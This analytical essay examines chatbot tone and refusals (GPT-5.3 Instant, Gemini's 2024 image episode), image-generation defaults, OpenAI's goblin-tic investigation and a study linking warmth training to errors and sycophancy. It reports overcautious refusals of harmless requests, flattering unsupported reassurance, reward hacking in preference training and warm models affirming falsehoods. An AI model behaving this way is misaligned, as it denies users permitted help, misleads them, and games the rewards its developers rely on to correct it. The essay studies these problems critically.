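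One objection is that a chatbot has no attitude to express. Contempt requires someone who feels it, so if a language model feels nothing, its words can't insult anyone, just as a lift doesn't insult its passengers by telling them to mind the doors. The earlier point about stock compliments strengthens this objection. If "Great question!" is empty because the chatbot adds it to every question, a stock reassurance should be empty too.

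Telling an adult that she isn't broken implies there is some reason to think she might be, no matter how many other people are told the same thing. "Great question!" can follow any question and implies little about the person asking, so the comparison with compliments fails.

The broader objection overlooks the company responsible for the words. Suppose a bank's software sends every married woman who applies for a loan a letter asking whether her husband approves. No employee felt contempt for any particular applicant, and perhaps no employee read the letter. The applicants would still be right to feel insulted and to blame the bank, which chose the software and could have checked what it sent. A chatbot's developer is in a similar position, except that it does not write each sentence and may not foresee a given phrase. That makes the wrong closer to carelessness than to contempt, though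 it is harder to excuse once users have told the developer what the phrase sounds like.

### From GPT-5.2 Instant to GPT-5.3 Instant

According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor*, people complained on Reddit in early 2026 that ChatGPT made them feel "infantilized" by assuming they were panicking when they only wanted information, and some cancelled their subscriptions. On 3 March OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 Instant, the model behind most ChatGPT conversations, with GPT-5.3 Instant, and announced on X that the new version "reduces the cringe".

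OpenAI's longer account of the "cringe" tone, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), describes something closer to presumption than to bad taste. It says the older model could come across as overbearing or as "making unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". It discusses this under conversational style, and covers needless refusals and "overly defensive or moralizing preambles" under a separate heading. Each heading includes a question with both models' answers.

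In the example about style, the user asks "why can't i find love in san francisco". GPT-5.2 Instant opens with "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you", then discusses the local ratio of men to women, long working hours and dating apps. OpenAI calls the opening unnecessary and unhelpful, and says GPT-5.3 Instant goes straight to the answer.

The new answer still contains plenty of reassurance. Its first sentence says that many "smart, attractive, socially capable people" struggle with dating in the city and that usually nothing is wrong with them. It adds that "You might not be the problem", that the city is harder for "high-quality people", and that this is "Not a personal failure". It also says the user wants authenticity and depth, "Based on how you talk about relationships", although the printed question is only eight words long. The model may have drawn on earlier conversations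 that OpenAI doesn't show. Judging by what is printed, though, the update removed a phrase that made the user sound damaged and kept, or added, claims that flatter him. People who found the old opening condescending may well prefer the new one, but it is no better supported.

In the other example, a user asks for help with trajectory calculations for "a really long-distance archery scenario". GPT-5.2 Instant agrees to help with the physics but declines to do calculations "aimed at accurately hitting a real target at long range", because they could make a weapon more effective. It lists five safe kinds of help, gives the standard formulas, and asks whether the question is for a game, a story, a physics lesson or real archery. GPT-5.3 Instant agrees to help and asks for the bow's draw weight, the arrow's mass, the distance and the wind. It then calculates that an arrow leaving the bow at 91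 metres per second would travel about 845 metres without air resistance, and 200 to 350 metres in practice.

GPT-5.3 Instant offers the launch angle for a real bow and a real target, which GPT-5.2 Instant had declined to calculate. OpenAI is therefore only partly right to present the difference as the loss of a lengthy preamble, on the grounds that the older model "eventually answers the question". The older model's limit was easy to get around, though, because it also offered to work out the range for any launch speed the user supplied.

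| Example | Change in wording | Change in willingness to help |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | The opening reassurance goes, and milder reassurance and flattery appear later | None |
| Archery | The long preamble about safety goes | The new model will calculate a shot at a real target |

Developers can justify dropping "you're not broken" with little more than evidence that the phrase annoys people and helps nobody, but to justify answering more questions about weapons, drugs or self-harm, they need evidence that the new answers are safe.

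### Whether safety scores fell

Press reports, including one by VentureBeat, said that GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor on some safety tests, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) confirms this. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave the models difficult conversations based on real ones and measured the share of replies that followed its content rules. In a second set, a simulated user kept a long conversation going, and OpenAI measured the share of the model's messages that followed the rules.

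| Test | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 87.4% | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Sexual content | 93.0% | 92.6% | 86.6% |
| Non-violent crime | 65.6% | 83.2% | 92.1% |
| Violent crime | 96.2% | 96.5% | 92.6% |
| Long conversations: self-harm | 84.5% | 92.0% | 91.1% |
| Long conversations: mental health | 83.2% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Long conversations: emotional reliance | 94.5% | 95.2% | 99.2% |

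OpenAI acknowledges that the model performed worse on sexual content and self-harm, and says that the decline on violent crime has low statistical significance. On the first self-harm test, rule-breaking replies rose from 7.7% to 10.5%. The company chose the test conversations because they are hard, so these rates don't measure ordinary use. When it tried the model on real users, it saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, and it says it will investigate why the results differ.

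The card does not link any of these changes to the new tone. If the model had become less cautious in general, its score on non-violent crime should have fallen too, but it rose by nine points. So the figures don't show that a less preachy model is less safe. Still, OpenAI released a model that users would find more pleasant while some of its scores on serious subjects were falling.

Results on health questions were mixed too. GPT-5.3 Instant was better than its predecessor at asking for missing information and at hedging where doubt was unavoidable. It declined most, by 10.1%, in emergency triage, especially in deciding whether to ask for more information before referring someone for care. The word "emergency" appears in the PDF of the card but not on OpenAI's web page for it.

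OpenAI's announcement and system card do not explain where the reassuring phrases came from. Many people assume they came from training the model to deal with users in distress, and there is some circumstantial evidence for this. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI added tests for signs of psychosis, mania and emotional dependence to its standard pre-release checks, and the mental-health score then rose from 83.2% to 100% with GPT-5.2 Instant, the model people complained about. The broadcaster Samaa TV connects the cautious tone with lawsuits against the company. But a model can also pick up a therapist's manner in other ways, for instance from raters who like sympathy. The mental-health score hardly changed when OpenAI cut back the phrases, so a model does not seem to need them to do well on that test.

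### How users judge refusals and lectures

People dislike refusals far more than lectures. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 votes between pairs of answers on Chatbot Arena. A classifier identified the refusals and labelled the reason given as ethical ("that would be inappropriate") or technical ("I have no access to live prices"). It also identified answers that began with a disclaimer but then did the task, such as one that began with a statement that the model did not encourage gambling and then gave the betting formula.

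| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer, then an answer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer, then an answer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Answers with an ethical disclaimer won slightly more often than normal ones, largely because they were often compared with refusals. After adjusting for the models involved, answer length and the type of opposing answer, Pasch estimates that an ethical disclaimer lowered the chance of winning by 7 percentage points, a technical disclaimer about the model's limitations by 10, and an ethical refusal by 37. When the model still answered, voters therefore minded an ethical disclaimer about as much as a technical one. The study covered models from before 2025,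 and each voter saw only one exchange.

People dislike refusals partly because they get no answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people correct answers, false answers and refusals that gave no moral reason. Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, but were still more satisfied with the false answers than with the refusals. A moral reason does seem to add to the dislike, because in Pasch's data ethical refusals did much worse than technical ones.

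The votes don't measure whether a refusal was right, because the person who wanted the answer votes and anyone it might have harmed does not. OpenAI's moderation software, which flags harmful content, did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal. Many of these were jokes or questions about cheating in video games, where the voters' annoyance is understandable. But even when the software did flag the prompt, refusals won only 11% of the time. By contrast, a second paper by Pasch, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), found that language models acting as judges rated ethical refusals much more favourably than people did. A developer who scores training answers with such a judge could unintentionally produce a model that is preachier than its users want.

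Votes don't measure whether a refusal makes users leave. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied this using logs of real conversations. A model's output is partly random, so the same model may refuse one risky prompt and answer a nearly identical one. Comparing what users do next gives an estimate of the refusal's effect. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and data set with enough cases, users were 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and the drop for GPT-4o on a similar set of prompts was about 3 points. However, sending another message is an ambiguous sign, since the user may be writing to argue.

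Users respond strongly to how a chatbot refuses. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reviews research that generally finds people prefer refusals with reasons and alternatives to bare ones. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people rate five kinds of response: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of something related, a full answer, and what they call partial compliance, which gives general information without the useful details. Each participant played both users with harmless purposes and users with harmful ones. For example, a user who asked for classic jokes might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people with.

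People liked full answers best, whatever purpose they had been given. Of the other four styles, they preferred partial compliance, which drew less than half the negative reaction of a flat refusal. The researchers recommend it to developers, but they define it as a reply that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague", with no statement that the chatbot is holding anything back. Someone who asks which household chemicals are dangerous together and gets general advice about ventilation may believe they now know. Partial compliance is therefore the least honest way to refuse in this respect, and a developer who tuned refusals by user ratings would reduce complaints about tone by making the chatbot less candid. General information with a plain "I've left out the quantities" would avoid the problem, but the study did not test it.

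*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) is the closest thing to an experiment on lecturing. Its 158 participants imagined, for instance, that they had high blood pressure and had decided to eat better, but were about to order fast food. A chatbot then objected. One version told them not to eat it and to eat fruit, vegetables and grains instead. A polite version asked whether they had considered a lighter meal. A third pretended to let its disapproval slip, then corrected itself.

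| Rating, from 1 to 7 | "You should not" | Polite suggestion | Pretended slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Felt threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |

The commanding version caused more resentment and persuaded less than the polite one, though nobody was very angry. The polite messages sometimes gave a reason, such as that vegetables might be healthier, which could explain part of their advantage. Participants also called the polite messages boring. If the result holds for real decisions as well as imagined dinners, a preachy tone can defeat the purpose of the advice, so a developer has a reason to change it even without considering users' feelings.

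### A warning that most readers don't need

The hardest complaints to judge concern warnings that irritate nearly everyone and protect a few. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot how to fast for three days, and 100 of them take insulin, which can make their blood sugar fall dangerously low during a fast. Half of the 100 already know this, and 20 of the rest would act on a one-line warning. The 9,900 people who don't take insulin would each spend three seconds reading it, or about eight hours in total. Keeping 20 people out of serious danger is well worth that time, even if all 9,900 complain.

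A developer can't apply that reasoning to one question at a time, because warnings compete for attention. *The problem with moralism*, a philosophical paper, argues that unwarranted moral criticism weakens the force of criticism that people deserve. The same may be true of warnings. Imagine 20 common questions, of which only two hide a serious danger, each to 100 readers. If the chatbot attaches a warning to all 20, readers learn to skim, and perhaps 10% of those at risk take notice:

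2 × 100 × 0.10 = 20 people protected

If it warns only on the two dangerous questions, and 40% take notice as a result, it protects 80 people. On these invented figures, both the irritated majority and the endangered minority are better off with fewer warnings. But this depends on how harmful the other 18 questions are. If each of them is dangerous to more than about 33 readers, warning on everything protects more people, even if only 10% take notice. Developers would need to measure how quickly readers stop heeding warnings, and none of the studies above did so.

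Wording can remove much of the remaining conflict. "If you take insulin, speak to your doctor first" tells the reader who needs it what to do without implying anything about the others, whereas "I'm concerned about your relationship with food" implies that all 10,000 may have a problem. A few of the people who ask why they can't find love may be in despair, but the reassurance in the San Francisco example, "you're not broken", gives them nothing to act on and suggests to everyone else that they might be broken. If a user had written that he hadn't left his flat for a month and saw no point in going on, a reply that began with his state of mind would be answering what he said.

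Sometimes nothing in a question shows whether the person asking is at risk. A person who asks how many sleeping tablets are dangerous may be a parent whose toddler has found the packet, a crime writer, or someone thinking of taking them. The parent needs the poison control number in the first line and may resent a sentence about suicide helplines further down. I think the sentence should stay, because it annoys the parent only briefly and the person it is meant for may not ask again. The parent's annoyance is still a good reason to put the poison control number first, keep the helpline sentence short, and leave out any suggestion to take a breath.

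## Default choices in generated images

A sentence can mention a nurse without giving the nurse's age, sex or skin colour, but a picture that shows the nurse's face can't. When a user types only "a nurse", the image generator has to choose all three, along with the uniform, the room and the light.

Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, call such requests underspecified. A picture of "a man counting money in a car" must show some country's banknotes and a steering wheel on one side or the other. "A woman eating breakfast beside her pet" requires a meal and an animal, and what counts as breakfast or a pet varies around the world. When a request omits these details, a model is likely to rely on correlations in its training data, the pictures and captions it learned from. If most of the bosses in that data are men, "a boss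 addressing workers" will probably produce a picture of a male boss.

Hutchinson and colleagues propose two ways of handling details that a prompt leaves open. A generator can keep the picture as vague as the words, for example by drawing a stick figure or turning the boss's face away. Or it can return several pictures that differ in those details. They think the second is usually more practical, because many ambiguities in language can't be reproduced in a picture. But somebody still has to decide which variations to include, and an app that returns one picture at a time can't show them side by side.

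### Looks, people and facts

Some complaints are about how the pictures look, such as skin that is too glossy, colours that are too orange, or a subject that is always in the middle of the frame. These resemble complaints about exclamation marks because another user may like the gloss, and asking for a different style will often solve the problem.

Even so, the look of a picture can carry content. Film-makers use low camera angles to make people seem powerful, as Hutchinson and colleagues note, so a generator that showed male managers from below and female managers from above would add a distinction nobody had asked for. Gloss also used to help people recognize AI images. In PetaPixel's *Google's Nano Banana Pro AI Model Further Erodes Trust in Photos* (2025), the content creator Jeremy Carrasco mentions pictures that look "a little too glossy or a little too smooth" among the signs. Removing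 the gloss satisfies the users who disliked it, but also makes it easier to pass a generated picture off as a photograph.

Other complaints are about who appears in the images. If a user asks for a surgeon ten times and gets ten men, no single picture is wrong, since many surgeons are men. Any fault shows up only across the whole set, as with the assistant that praised nearly every business plan.

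A picture is wrong if it contradicts history, some other fact or the user's instructions. The photo app that turned a dark-skinned friend white made this kind of mistake. Hutchinson and colleagues give the example of a request for a non-venomous Australian spider, where a picture of the wrong species could endanger an animal lover.

### Ten pictures of a judge

Suppose 30% of the judges in a country are women, but only 10% of the judges in a model's training pictures are. A user there asks for ten pictures of a judge. The developer could have the model show three women to match the workforce, one to match the training pictures, or five to show equal numbers of women and men.

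Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, measure how far a set of pictures is from a chosen target. They take the difference between the actual and the target share for each group, square it and add up the results. If three of the ten judges are women and the target is an even split, the error is

(0.3 − 0.5)² + (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.08

| Rule | Women, men | Question the rule suits | Error against workforce | Error against training pictures | Error against even split |
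|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the workforce | 3, 7 | Who does this job here now? | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Match the training pictures | 1, 9 | Whom do existing pictures of judges show? | 0.08 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Spread evenly | 5, 5 | Who could do this job? | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0 |

Each rule meets its own target exactly but misses the other two. A newspaper illustrating an article about today's courts might want three women, a researcher studying stock photographs might want one, and a school making a careers poster might want five. The formula doesn't determine which target to use, and Nizam and Davis don't claim to know the correct one. Users of their system choose a target, and the system then requests pictures of each group in matching proportions.

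Matching pictures to the workforce requires choosing a country and a year, and no workforce figures exist for a prompt like "a happy person". For such prompts, Nizam and Davis's system spreads the pictures evenly over six skin types unless the user chooses otherwise.

The result of an even racial spread depends on how someone has divided people into groups, so it is less neutral than it sounds. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) uses three racial categories, Asian, Black and white, so an even spread would make a third of the people Asian and a third white. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a safety report on ChatGPT's image generator, uses seven categories and counts East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people separately. An even spread over those seven would make 43% of the people Asian and 14% white.

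Generated images that match the training pictures reflect human choices, even though matching them may look like leaving the model alone. Photographers chose whom to photograph, and the developer chose which of their pictures to use.

A model can also follow none of these rules. One that always draws the most common kind of judge will draw a man every time, turning a 70% majority into 100%, and a user who asks for a single picture has no way of noticing.

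### The Gemini episode of February 2024

In early February 2024, Google let its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people. Within three weeks, users were sharing its pictures of Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers. Many were also angry that Gemini apparently refused to draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024). *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke". On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

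The next day, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan published the company's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because it had users all over the world, and someone who asked for football players or a person walking a dog would probably not want to see only one ethnicity.

Raghavan named two faults. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", which would include the Vikings and the Nazi soldiers. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. He said a user who asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that. Google promised extensive testing before letting Gemini draw people again.

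The historical pictures came from a rule applied too widely. Showing a range of people suits a request for dog walkers, but a user who asks for German soldiers of 1943 and gets a racially mixed unit is misinformed, even if he likes the picture. The refusals also failed Google's own standard, since Raghavan said the company had not wanted Gemini to refuse to create pictures of any particular group.

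It is harder to say whether Google's aim was also wrong, because Raghavan's account, written after the event, doesn't show whether Google had told its developers beforehand to make an exception for history. If it had, the aim was sound and training failed to carry it out; otherwise, the aim itself was incomplete.

The public also disagreed about whether a request for a dog walker should produce a range of people at all. Some of those who called Google "woke" would presumably have objected to that range even if the tool had shown every Viking as white. Other people would object if it showed only white dog walkers. Like the disagreement over the tobacco company's business plan, this one is about values and involves no malfunction that a repair could fix. Google apologized for the inaccurate pictures and the refusals, but not for wanting to show a range.

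OpenAI's report on the image generator it added to ChatGPT in March 2025 shows how extra caution can lead to needless refusals. OpenAI tested its filters alone and then with the chat model also able to refuse. On prompts drawn from testers' attempts to break the rules, letting the model refuse raised the share of safe results from 95.5% to 97.1%, but lowered the share of permitted requests that went through from 94.1% to 85.6%. On prompts meant to reflect ordinary use, the share of permitted requests that went through fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%. OpenAI was loosening its rules at the time. In remarks quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*, Joanne Jang argued that AI companies' staff should not be "the arbiters" of what people may create.

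### What asking for diversity costs in accuracy

The Gemini pictures led researchers to test whether a general instruction to show diverse people makes historical pictures less accurate. For *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) compiled 756 entries, each naming a historical event and a group of people who took part. GPT-4o proposed the events and used Wikipedia to label the races or sexes involved. Two volunteers checked 130 entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

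DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion then drew each group from a plain prompt and from two prompts that encouraged diversity, one of which asked for people "from diverse gender / racial groups". Wan and colleagues could not include Gemini because Google had paused its generation of pictures of people. Software sorted the faces into seven racial groups or two sexes. Each picture scored a point for every group it correctly included or left out.

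With the plain prompt, DALL-E 3 correctly included or left out 64.9% of the seven racial groups. The diversity prompts lowered this to about 56.5%, and they lowered Stable Diffusion's score from 63.7% to about 60%. Tossing a coin for each group would score 50% on average, so even the plain-prompt pictures weren't very accurate. DALL-E 3 showed about 1.3 racial groups too many with the plain prompt and about 2.1 too many with the diversity prompts.

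Wan and colleagues' main result is an 11% average fall in accuracy. The results for race are more reliable than those for gender, where one set of DALL-E 3 scores is identical to Stable Diffusion's on all four measures, which looks like a copying error.

In the racial part of the test, the diversity prompts increased variety in 54.7% of cases, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those. In the rest, accuracy held steady or improved, perhaps because the picture made without the prompt had left out people who were really there.

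As a remedy, the researchers also had a language model look up who had taken part in the event and add those facts to the prompt. With Wikipedia as the source, DALL-E 3 scored about 69%, higher than with the plain prompt. This method had an advantage, though, because the model searched Wikipedia in the same way the researchers had when they prepared the correct answers.

Still, the experiment suggests that the loss of accuracy comes mainly from applying one instruction to every request. OpenAI's tests fit this explanation. Between DALL-E 3 and the company's March 2025 image generator, the share of white people in pictures of individuals fell from 90% to 67%, while the score on requests with only one realistic answer, such as "the founding fathers", rose from 92% to 97%.

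When an image departs from the historical record, it matters whether the user or the developer asked for the change. If a theatre director wants a poster with a Black George Washington, OpenAI expects the model to draw one despite the inaccuracy. The same picture would mislead a pupil who had asked only for "the founding fathers" and didn't know that the developer had told the model to vary the people it draws.

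### What image models draw now

More recent measurements show a very different default from the one that embarrassed Google. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) asked Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for photorealistic pictures of "a person", "an individual", "someone" and "a human being", 400 times each.

| | Nano Banana | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 93.7% | 29.4% |
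| White people | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Black people | 0 of 1,600 | 38 of 1,600 |
| Average apparent age | 26.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Image 1.5 drew a man 99.2% of the time when asked for "a human being", but a woman 72.5% of the time when asked for "someone". It is hard to think of a policy that would produce this difference, so it is probably an unintended effect of training.

Software classified the faces by race and sex, and it may have missed some variety. The skin tones in Nano Banana's images ranged more widely than the racial labels suggest. Balestri also found that blush and warm make-up on the women affected the skin tone measurements, so a complaint about how a picture looks can be hard to separate from one about who appears in it.

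Even allowing for such errors, a set of 1,600 people in which nobody looks Black fits neither a workforce rule nor an even spread, at least for a product used worldwide. It also conflicts with the developers' stated aims. Raghavan said Gemini should show a range of people, and OpenAI says its model should reflect a range of possibilities instead of "defaulting exclusively to the most common demographics". A complaint about these defaults can therefore appeal to a standard that both companies accept. The 67% figure came from different prompts, including "a doctor", so comparing it with this result doesn't show that OpenAI's generators have become less varied since March 2025.

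*Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) compared 8,000 pictures from four versions of Stable Diffusion with US workforce figures for 20 occupations. The share of women was lower in the pictures than in the workforce by an average of 20 to 31 percentage points, depending on the version. Women make up 82% of American social workers, but only 22% of those drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1. Some people defend such defaults on the grounds that models only reflect the world, but the pictures of social workers match neither the workforce nor the stereotype of social work as a woman's job.

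Other models do follow the stereotypes. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) found that they mostly depicted nurses, hairdressers and librarians as female and chief executives as male, though it used only ten pictures per occupation from each model.

Gupta and Brown's results also show that whether the model improved depends on whether the target is the workforce or an even split between women and men. Between the oldest version and the newest, the average shortfall of women compared with the workforce shrank from 27.1 points to 20.4, while the average distance from an even split hardly changed, from 28.9 points to 29.1.

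Requests that name a place come closer to having a factual answer. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compared pictures from several models with US census figures, using prompts such as "A person from Baltimore". Google's Imagen 4 Fast was one of the two closest to the census overall, but about 31% of its pictures would have had to show someone of another race to match. It underrepresented Black people for every prompt where their census share was above 5%. Someone who saw a hundred of its pictures of people from Baltimore would get the wrong idea of a city where most people are Black, even though a single picture of a white person from Baltimore isn't false.

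Defaults also affect images of objects. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) prompted five models for images of cars, cups, sofas and other products, with and without mentioning the kind of person they were for. The images made without that detail looked most like those for middle-aged or white people and least like those for women or the elderly. This is a much weaker ground for complaint, since an older user loses little when a generated sofa doesn't match their taste.

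A chatbot's explanation can make a questionable default worse. Snyder reports in *ChatGPT made pictures of 1,125 people at work* that several Black, Asian and Latino people came out white. Asked about its assumptions, ChatGPT described one white figure as "a neutral guess based on common defaults". Such explanations are poor evidence of how the model made the picture, but calling the choice neutral is still misleading. It would be more honest to say, "You didn't specify, so I picked one."

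Developers could let users see and change the defaults. *DiffusionWorldViewer* (De Simone, 2023) describes a tool that displays the mix of genders, races and ages in a model's pictures and lets users edit it. In a study with 18 people, the tool helped them produce pictures closer to their own views. But this wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to what the public learns from other users' pictures.

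Changing the mix of people in generated images also doesn't change the roles they play. A picture of five white doctors treating five Black patients is evenly split by race, but it still shows white people as helpers and Black people as needing help. *'We can see a savage'* (Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues, 2025) is a case study of the "colonial gaze" in generative AI. Finding that kind of fault requires looking at what the people in the pictures are doing as well as counting them.

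## Whether tone can be trained without changing content

From late 2025, ChatGPT increasingly used goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. Programmers will disagree about whether they like a software bug being called a "little goblin", and none of them is mistaken, so a complaint about it is a matter of taste by the definitions used here.

Yet nobody at OpenAI had decided that ChatGPT should talk about goblins. The habit came from a mistake in training, so the complaint describes a harmless symptom of a fault. The cause is still worth finding, because a harmless symptom can come from a serious fault as well as a trivial one. False praise for a business plan is different, because the praise itself does the damage.

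If developers could change a model's manner without changing anything else, a stylistic oddity would always be a matter of taste. OpenAI's help page on ChatGPT's characteristics implies that they can, since it offers a new "vibe" with the same capabilities. Several experiments have tested this assumption and support it only in part.

### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that began after the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked the team to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look alarming at the time, but GPT-5.4 brought a larger one a few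 months later.

Goblin mentions were concentrated among people who had chosen Nerdy, an optional personality that used a system prompt for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses had, on average, about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

The prompt explained part of this, and OpenAI traced the rest to training. It had used a reward signal to teach its models the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, this signal tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as creature words became more common in training examples with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in examples without it.

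OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then strengthened the habit. Some of the playful answers that earned high rewards happened to mention goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. OpenAI reused some of the model's answers as examples for fine-tuning, which made goblins even more likely.

A small preference can grow quickly in such a loop. Suppose 1% of answers mention a goblin, and each round of training multiplies the odds of a goblin by 1.5. After ten rounds the odds are

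(1 ÷ 99) × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.58

which means that about 37% of answers mention one. The figures are invented, but they show how a habit that looks trivial in one model can become conspicuous a few versions later.

GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with those words. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. It had retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered its training data, but it had already begun to train GPT-5.5 when it found the cause. It therefore resorted to an instruction in the system prompt of Codex, its programming tool. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that the prompt forbade any mention of such creatures unless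 it was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

This is the company's own account, and outsiders can't check the data behind it. It also describes only the spread of a word, not any loss of accuracy or worse conduct. But more serious habits could spread the same way. A reward meant for one personality could make a model more agreeable everywhere, and that would be much harder to find because agreement has no distinctive word to search for.

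### Other tics and their causes

Researchers know less about where most other tics come from. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". By that definition, a frequent word isn't necessarily a tic. For example, a chatbot may often write "boil" in recipes because many recipes involve boiling.

The best-known example is "delve", which chatbots used far more than people did. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper about chatbots' habit of correcting a phrase for emphasis, describes Juzek and Ward's research into words that chatbots overuse. They found no evidence that the model's design, its method of choosing words or its original training text was responsible. Their results are consistent with training on human ratings as the cause, but they left the question open. *Artificial Epanorthosis*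 suggests that emphatic self-correction may have the same cause, but presents this as an inference.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) shows in more detail how tics form. A chatbot was trained for supportive, clinical conversations using a reward that predicts which replies people prefer. As the chatbot found ways to earn the reward without giving better replies, the system added penalties for them. One penalty was for dashes that broke up nearly every clause and mimicked depth "without adding clinical substance". Another, added 15 training steps later, was for reassuring people that an exercise wouldn't be a burden before they had agreed to try it.

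In this case, the dashes and the reassurance were both signs that the model was gaming the same reward, though a reader might dismiss the dashes as a matter of taste and find the reassurance presumptuous.

### Training models to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher ran the most direct test of whether tone and content are independent, published in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They reasoned that people often soften hard truths or tell white lies to keep a relationship friendly. In the human writing that models learn from, warm language should therefore appear alongside a reluctance to contradict, and a model trained to produce more of one might produce more of the other.

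Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, from a public collection called ShareGPT. GPT-4o then rewrote each reply in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal language and validation, under instructions to preserve its exact meaning and factual accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion. Human raters confirmed that the new models sounded warmer.

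The researchers tested each model before and after this training on questions with checkable answers. They used 500 trivia questions, 500 about common misconceptions, 500 medical questions and 125 designed to draw out disinformation. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the set. After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. Adjusting for differences between models and question sets, the researchers estimate an overall rise of 7.43 points.

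A public summary with the same title (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) gives examples of the errors. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models call the idea a hoax. A warm one might reply that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!" The friendly tone seems to keep the model from saying no, even though the answer doesn't flatter the user or agree with any view they have stated.

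The gap between warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote.

| What the user's message contains | Extra errors from the warm model, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.24 |
| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11 |
| The question, a false belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

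Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. Sadness widened the gap by 60%, so accuracy fell furthest for people who might most want a friendly reply.

Warm models make more mistakes even when the user states no belief, by 6.8 points in the calculation that covers these cases. The false belief therefore adds about four of the 11 points for false beliefs, and those four are a better estimate of the increase in sycophancy than the full 11.

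These averages are hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which says that warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher. None of the question-set averages reaches 10 points, and even a false belief combined with an emotion brings the average gap only to 12.1. The article never specifies which comparisons produced the larger range, which presumably describes the worst combinations of model, question set and message. The averages better show what warmth training typically does. They are not small, since errors rose by about 60% relative to each question set's starting rate.

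### Was warmth the cause?

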